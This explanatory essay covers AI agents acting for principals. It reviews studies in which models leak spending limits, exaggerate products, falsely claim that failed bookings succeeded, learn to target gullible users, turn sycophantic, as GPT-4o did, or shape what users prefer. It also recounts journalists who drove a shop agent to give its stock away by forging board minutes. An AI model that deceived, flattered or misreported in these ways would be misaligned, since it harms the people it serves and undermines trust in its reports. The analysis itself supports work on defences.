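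Revealing the limit was usually more common than breaking it. In one case, an agent asked a broadband company for $165 in compensation but mentioned that its client would accept $145, and it got $145. When Liu added a sentence to the rule-based program's messages stating the limit, the program's average gain fell from 70 percent of what was available to nothing. This is close to a worst case, because the simulated opponent always exploits such a slip, while Liu notes that language models often fail to. The tests also left out the strongest commercial models.

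PrincipalBench (Li and Shi, 2026) had also tested agents with private limits, but against another language model that applied social pressure. Liu reports its main finding that instructions and further training can make agents leak less but also refuse too much. Liu saw a similar trade-off when he gave PrincipalBench's instructions to one of his own models. It committed fewer breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59 to 26 percent, and its rate of faithful results fell by 7 percentage points.

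*Loyal Agents* (2026) is broader, with 10,298 test cases. Some involve information that the other side can exploit, and others involve outside influence on the agent's decisions, for example in financial advice and shopping. The second group is closer to the commission problem, because someone other than the principal is trying to affect the agent's choices.

An agent may overpay because it earns a commission or because it reveals the principal's spending limit. The difference matters little to the principal but a great deal to developers, since banning commissions won't stop an agent from revealing too much. Liu also tried a software check that blocked any binding step the principal had not authorised. It prevented nearly all the unauthorised agreements, but the agent revealed secrets as before because the check did not cover its messages.

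## What happens when an agent is rewarded for satisfaction ratings

A booking agent that earns no commission has no reason to favour one hotel over another, but its developers still have to choose what to reward. An obvious choice is its principal's satisfaction rating minus the price, converted at her exchange rate. That reward covers both things she cares about, but it gives the agent a reason to raise her rating in ways that don't benefit her.

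### The cheapest way to a higher rating

Suppose a point is worth $50 to the principal, so λ is 0.02. In the invented hotel example, A is worth 6 − 0.02 × 90 = 4.2 points to her and B is worth 5.2, so the agent should book B. But the agent can instead book A and spend another $10 of her money on presentation, such as a gift-wrapped welcome card and a message congratulating her on a clever choice. This raises her rating by 2 points without improving the stay.

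| Booking | Total cost | True satisfaction | Rating | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with presentation | $100 | 6 | 8 | **6.0** | 4.0 |
| B | $140 | 8 | 8 | 5.2 | **5.2** |

An agent that maximises the measured score books A. This leaves the principal 1.2 points worse off than B would have, a loss of $60 at her exchange rate.

In general, the agent raises the rating by whichever means costs least per point. Moving from A to B costs $25 a point, while presentation costs $5 a point. If presentation added two points to any room, the agent would book B and pay for presentation there too. The measured score would be 7.0, and the principal would lose only the $10 spent on presentation. The example assumes that presentation works only in A, perhaps because guests like to hear that they have found a bargain. The principal loses much more when a cheap trick replaces a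 real improvement than when it is added to one.

Developers can't fix this by giving the rating less weight. If they value a rating point at $20 instead of $50, the agent stops paying for better rooms but still pays for presentation. A flattering message costs nothing, so the agent gains by sending one at any weight above zero.

Price checks can catch an agent that overspends, but they would miss this problem because A with presentation costs $40 less than B. An auditor would also have to decide whether the presentation was worth anything to the principal, because any enjoyment she got from the card belongs in S.

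### Ratings given before the consequences

Many services ask for a rating as soon as a conversation ends, before the customer knows whether she bought the right thing. Her rating then depends on her expectations, which the agent has just influenced. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what an AI system learns from such ratings.

The researchers trained small language models as chatbots to advise customers in a simulated shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger model played the customer and judged which of two conversations was better. The training then made the chatbot more likely to behave as it had in the preferred conversation. This is a simulated version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF),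 a standard way of training chatbots.

Liang and colleagues compared the ratings with a measure of what each customer really got:

- A customer who bought nothing scored 0.
- A customer whose purchase failed the requirement scored −1.
- Any other customer scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid.

This is a simple combined utility for money and satisfaction. If the principal needed a quiet room and only B and C were quiet, B would score 1, C 0.58 and A −1. The measure is crude because a mistake that costs $20 counts as much as one that costs $2,000.

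As the chatbots trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero. They learned to exaggerate products' good points and leave out the bad ones. One told a customer that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did. Chatbots that recommended restaurants or advised on online courses also earned better ratings while serving their users less well.

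Liang and colleagues propose letting the evaluator see the consequences before rating the conversation. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they have another model simulate what happens after the customer decides. That model can work without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot cannot improve its score by raising false hopes. Even if the simulation gets some outcomes wrong, its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

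To test this on people, the researchers recruited 200 participants online, and 100 used each version of the chatbot. Participants gave one rating after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and they could return it. Afterward, everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
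|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, customers of the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing. A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. For the first chatbot, that rating had no significant correlation with true utility, so it no longer helped identify which customers had been well served. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once someone optimises it.

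The experiment is good evidence for delayed ratings where the truth comes out quickly and is easy to state. The researchers gave the participants a list of requirements, and the new information was whether the product met them. A hotel guest has no such list, so a delay helps only if the effect of the presentation wears off before she gives her rating. Waiting until checkout doesn't help if she still remembers the welcome card fondly. In the hotel example, the agent returns to B if less than 1.2 of the two extra points remain when she gives her rating.

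Some consequences also take a long time to appear. A tenant may need a year to find out whether a lower rent was worth a longer commute. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages and leave that problem to future work.

### Learning which users to mislead

The shoppers in that study were all easy to mislead because none could see the products' features. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, also studied cases where only a few users reward bad behaviour. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

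One of their scenarios resembles the hotel example. A user asks the agent to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give poor feedback when the agent mentioned the error, so it learned not to mention it. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded. Other times it asked for more details as if nothing had happened, or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea.

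In another scenario, users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and asked the model for support. In one version, only 2 percent of users would reward the model for encouraging them. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged them, but still gave everyone else sensible advice. In the main experiment, the background information implied that these users were gullible or overdependent, but the model also learned to target them without that hint.

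A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2 percent of such users. This matters for proxy agents because they need to know a lot about their principals, and the same facts that help an agent choose the right room can help it work out which excuses the principal will accept.

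Williams and colleagues tried two ways to limit the harmful behaviour the model learned. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking scenario the agent then learned to talk users out of booking, rather than to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded. The filter had trouble detecting this subtler harmful behaviour.

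These experiments used simulated feedback and models from 2024, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so their exact results may not apply to current systems. Pan and colleagues have since found newer models misreporting offers to the users they were negotiating for. But they did not train those models on users' ratings, so their results can't show whether training on ratings causes misreporting. OpenAI provides a case involving a later model and real users.

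### A chatbot update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company had decided that something was wrong, and the next day it began to restore the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks happened.

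OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback.

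The case is weaker evidence than an experiment because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI has not shown how the model would have behaved with the other changes but without the ratings, and it describes its explanation as an early assessment.

The reason the tests before the release failed is clearer. OpenAI had given the model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it. The results were good, but a model that has learned to please users at the expense of their interests will do better on tests of whether it pleases them. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it. The company had no test specifically for sycophancy at that stage.

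OpenAI promised to add such tests, to let some users try new models earlier, and to block a release over problems testers notice, even when the numbers look good. It published these plans a week after the release, before it could know whether they would work. The equivalent for a booking agent would be at least one check that doesn't affect its reward, such as having someone inspect a sample of the rooms.

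### When the agent changes what the principal wants

In all of these cases, the rating misrepresented what the user had received. An agent can also earn a sincere high rating by changing what the principal wants.

Suppose a thrifty principal values a point at $20 and needs a room for ten nights, with the same three hotels available each night. Three nights in C would give her a taste for comfort, and she would then value a point at $200. At her original rate, a night in A is worth 1.5 points and a night in C is worth −3. At her new rate, a night in C is worth 7.8 points.

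If the agent always books A, the ten nights are worth 15 points to her. If it always books C, the first three nights cost her 9 points, but the other seven bring 54.6, for a total of 45.6. An agent that maximises her satisfaction as she judges it each night therefore books C throughout. She would have objected at the start, but by the end she sincerely approves. (Counting in dollars instead of points also favours C.)

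*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the choice that developers face. In its notation, θₜ is the principal's preferences at time t, and R_θₜ is the reward function that scores an action by those preferences. Most training methods assume that θ never changes. If it does change, developers have to choose which θ should score each action, and the paper compares eight ways to do so.

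| Whose judgement counts | Why it seems right | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | She is the one living through it | The agent may change her so that she is easier to satisfy |
| Hers at the end | People often judge best in hindsight | Any change is acceptable if she ends up approving |
| Hers at the start | The agent gains nothing by changing her mind | It ignores later changes that she has good reasons for |
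| What hers would have been without the agent | She can still change in her own way | The agent can't help her to improve on that |
| Hers at each moment, but the agent may not affect how her preferences develop | It rules out influence | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
| Hers at each moment, but the agent looks only one step ahead | The agent can't plan to change her over time | Tricks that work at once still pay |
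| A single set of preferences chosen as the correct one | It settles every conflict | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| Every version of her that could exist | No version ends up worse off than without the agent | The versions may agree on nothing |

An agent that served the thrifty principal's starting preferences would book A every night. This may seem safe, but the agent would keep booking A even if she hurt her back on the fourth day and needed a better bed. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to start writing. He finds that he hates the life, but the assistant keeps him at it because it still goes by his original preferences.

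Carroll and colleagues propose the last answer in the table themselves. The agent may act only if every possible version of the principal would like the result at least as much as having no agent. Among the plans that pass, it chooses one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. If she would book A for herself every night, the agent can't book B or C, because her thrifty version would object. It could book a $90 room that scored 7, since both versions would prefer that to A. The rule is safe, but it would often leave the agent with nothing useful to do.

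Carroll and colleagues conclude that none of the eight answers works everywhere. A better formula alone would not solve the problem, because the same scores could describe a woman who has denied herself comfort for years out of habit and is delighted to discover how well she can sleep. Whether the agent has helped or manipulated her depends on facts missing from the scores, such as whether it told her what it was doing. An agent could ask her at the start whether she would like to try better hotels. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models might include people's preferences about how their own preferences change.

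Developers can also limit how far ahead the agent plans. In the hotel example, changing her taste earns the agent more points only if it plans at least six nights ahead. Over five nights, booking C throughout is worth 6.6 points and booking A is worth 7.5, so an agent that plans only five nights ahead doesn't try to change her taste.

But a short horizon doesn't always protect people. Carroll and colleagues also describe a recommender system that can show clickbait, which gets attention now but makes users trust its recommendations less. The system always shows clickbait if it plans one step ahead, but avoids it if it plans further ahead. The right horizon depends on whether influencing users raises the system's reward early or late.

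All of this is theory, based on small invented examples in which the developers already know how the person's preferences will change. In exploratory training with conversations of up to ten steps, Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result gives little reassurance that better training methods would be safe.

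### Pleasing the wrong person

An agent may also please someone other than its principal. When an agent runs a shop, its principal is the owner, but it talks mostly with customers. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, studied this by having Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack.

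Customers soon talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and some got items free, including a tungsten cube. Claudius also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money. An employee pointed out that almost all of the customers were Anthropic employees, who qualified for a 25 percent discount. Claudius then announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

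Nobody was rewarding Claudius for customer ratings. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests, but did not test this. Eagerness to please can't explain every mistake. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. Accepting would have pleased the customer and made money for the owner, but Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

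Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on newer models, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic counts this required research among the most effective changes, which is some support for checking prices before a deal as well as auditing them afterwards. But the developers changed several things at once, and the customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

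Anthropic had less success with a supervisor, a second agent that acted as chief executive. After it was added, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But the supervisor approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop even more per sale than discounts did. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic says they shared many weaknesses.

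The *Wall Street Journal* then tried the system in its newsroom. In an account reprinted by To Vima, one of its reporters says that Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing purposes". According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), nearly 70 journalists took part and twice persuaded it to cut every price to zero. One method was to forge the minutes of a board meeting that suspended the supervisor's authority. Both agents accepted the forgery, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*, and the shop lost more than $1,000 in three weeks.

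The journalists were trying to break the system, and ordinary customers would probably try less hard. But anyone who sells to a proxy agent, or buys from one, has a financial reason to try. The sums are also growing, and in 2026 Andon Labs gave another Claude-based agent $100,000 and a company credit card to run a shop in San Francisco, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

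The newsroom agent could spend up to $80 on each purchase without approval, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. A spending limit like this covers only part of the risk, because it doesn't stop an agent from giving away what it has already bought. The owner could also have the checkout software reject any price below cost unless she approves it through a channel that customers can't use. Customers could still persuade the agent to offer them a free PlayStation, but the checkout would block the sale. Liu's negotiation tests give some reason to expect this to work, since a similar check on binding steps prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements.
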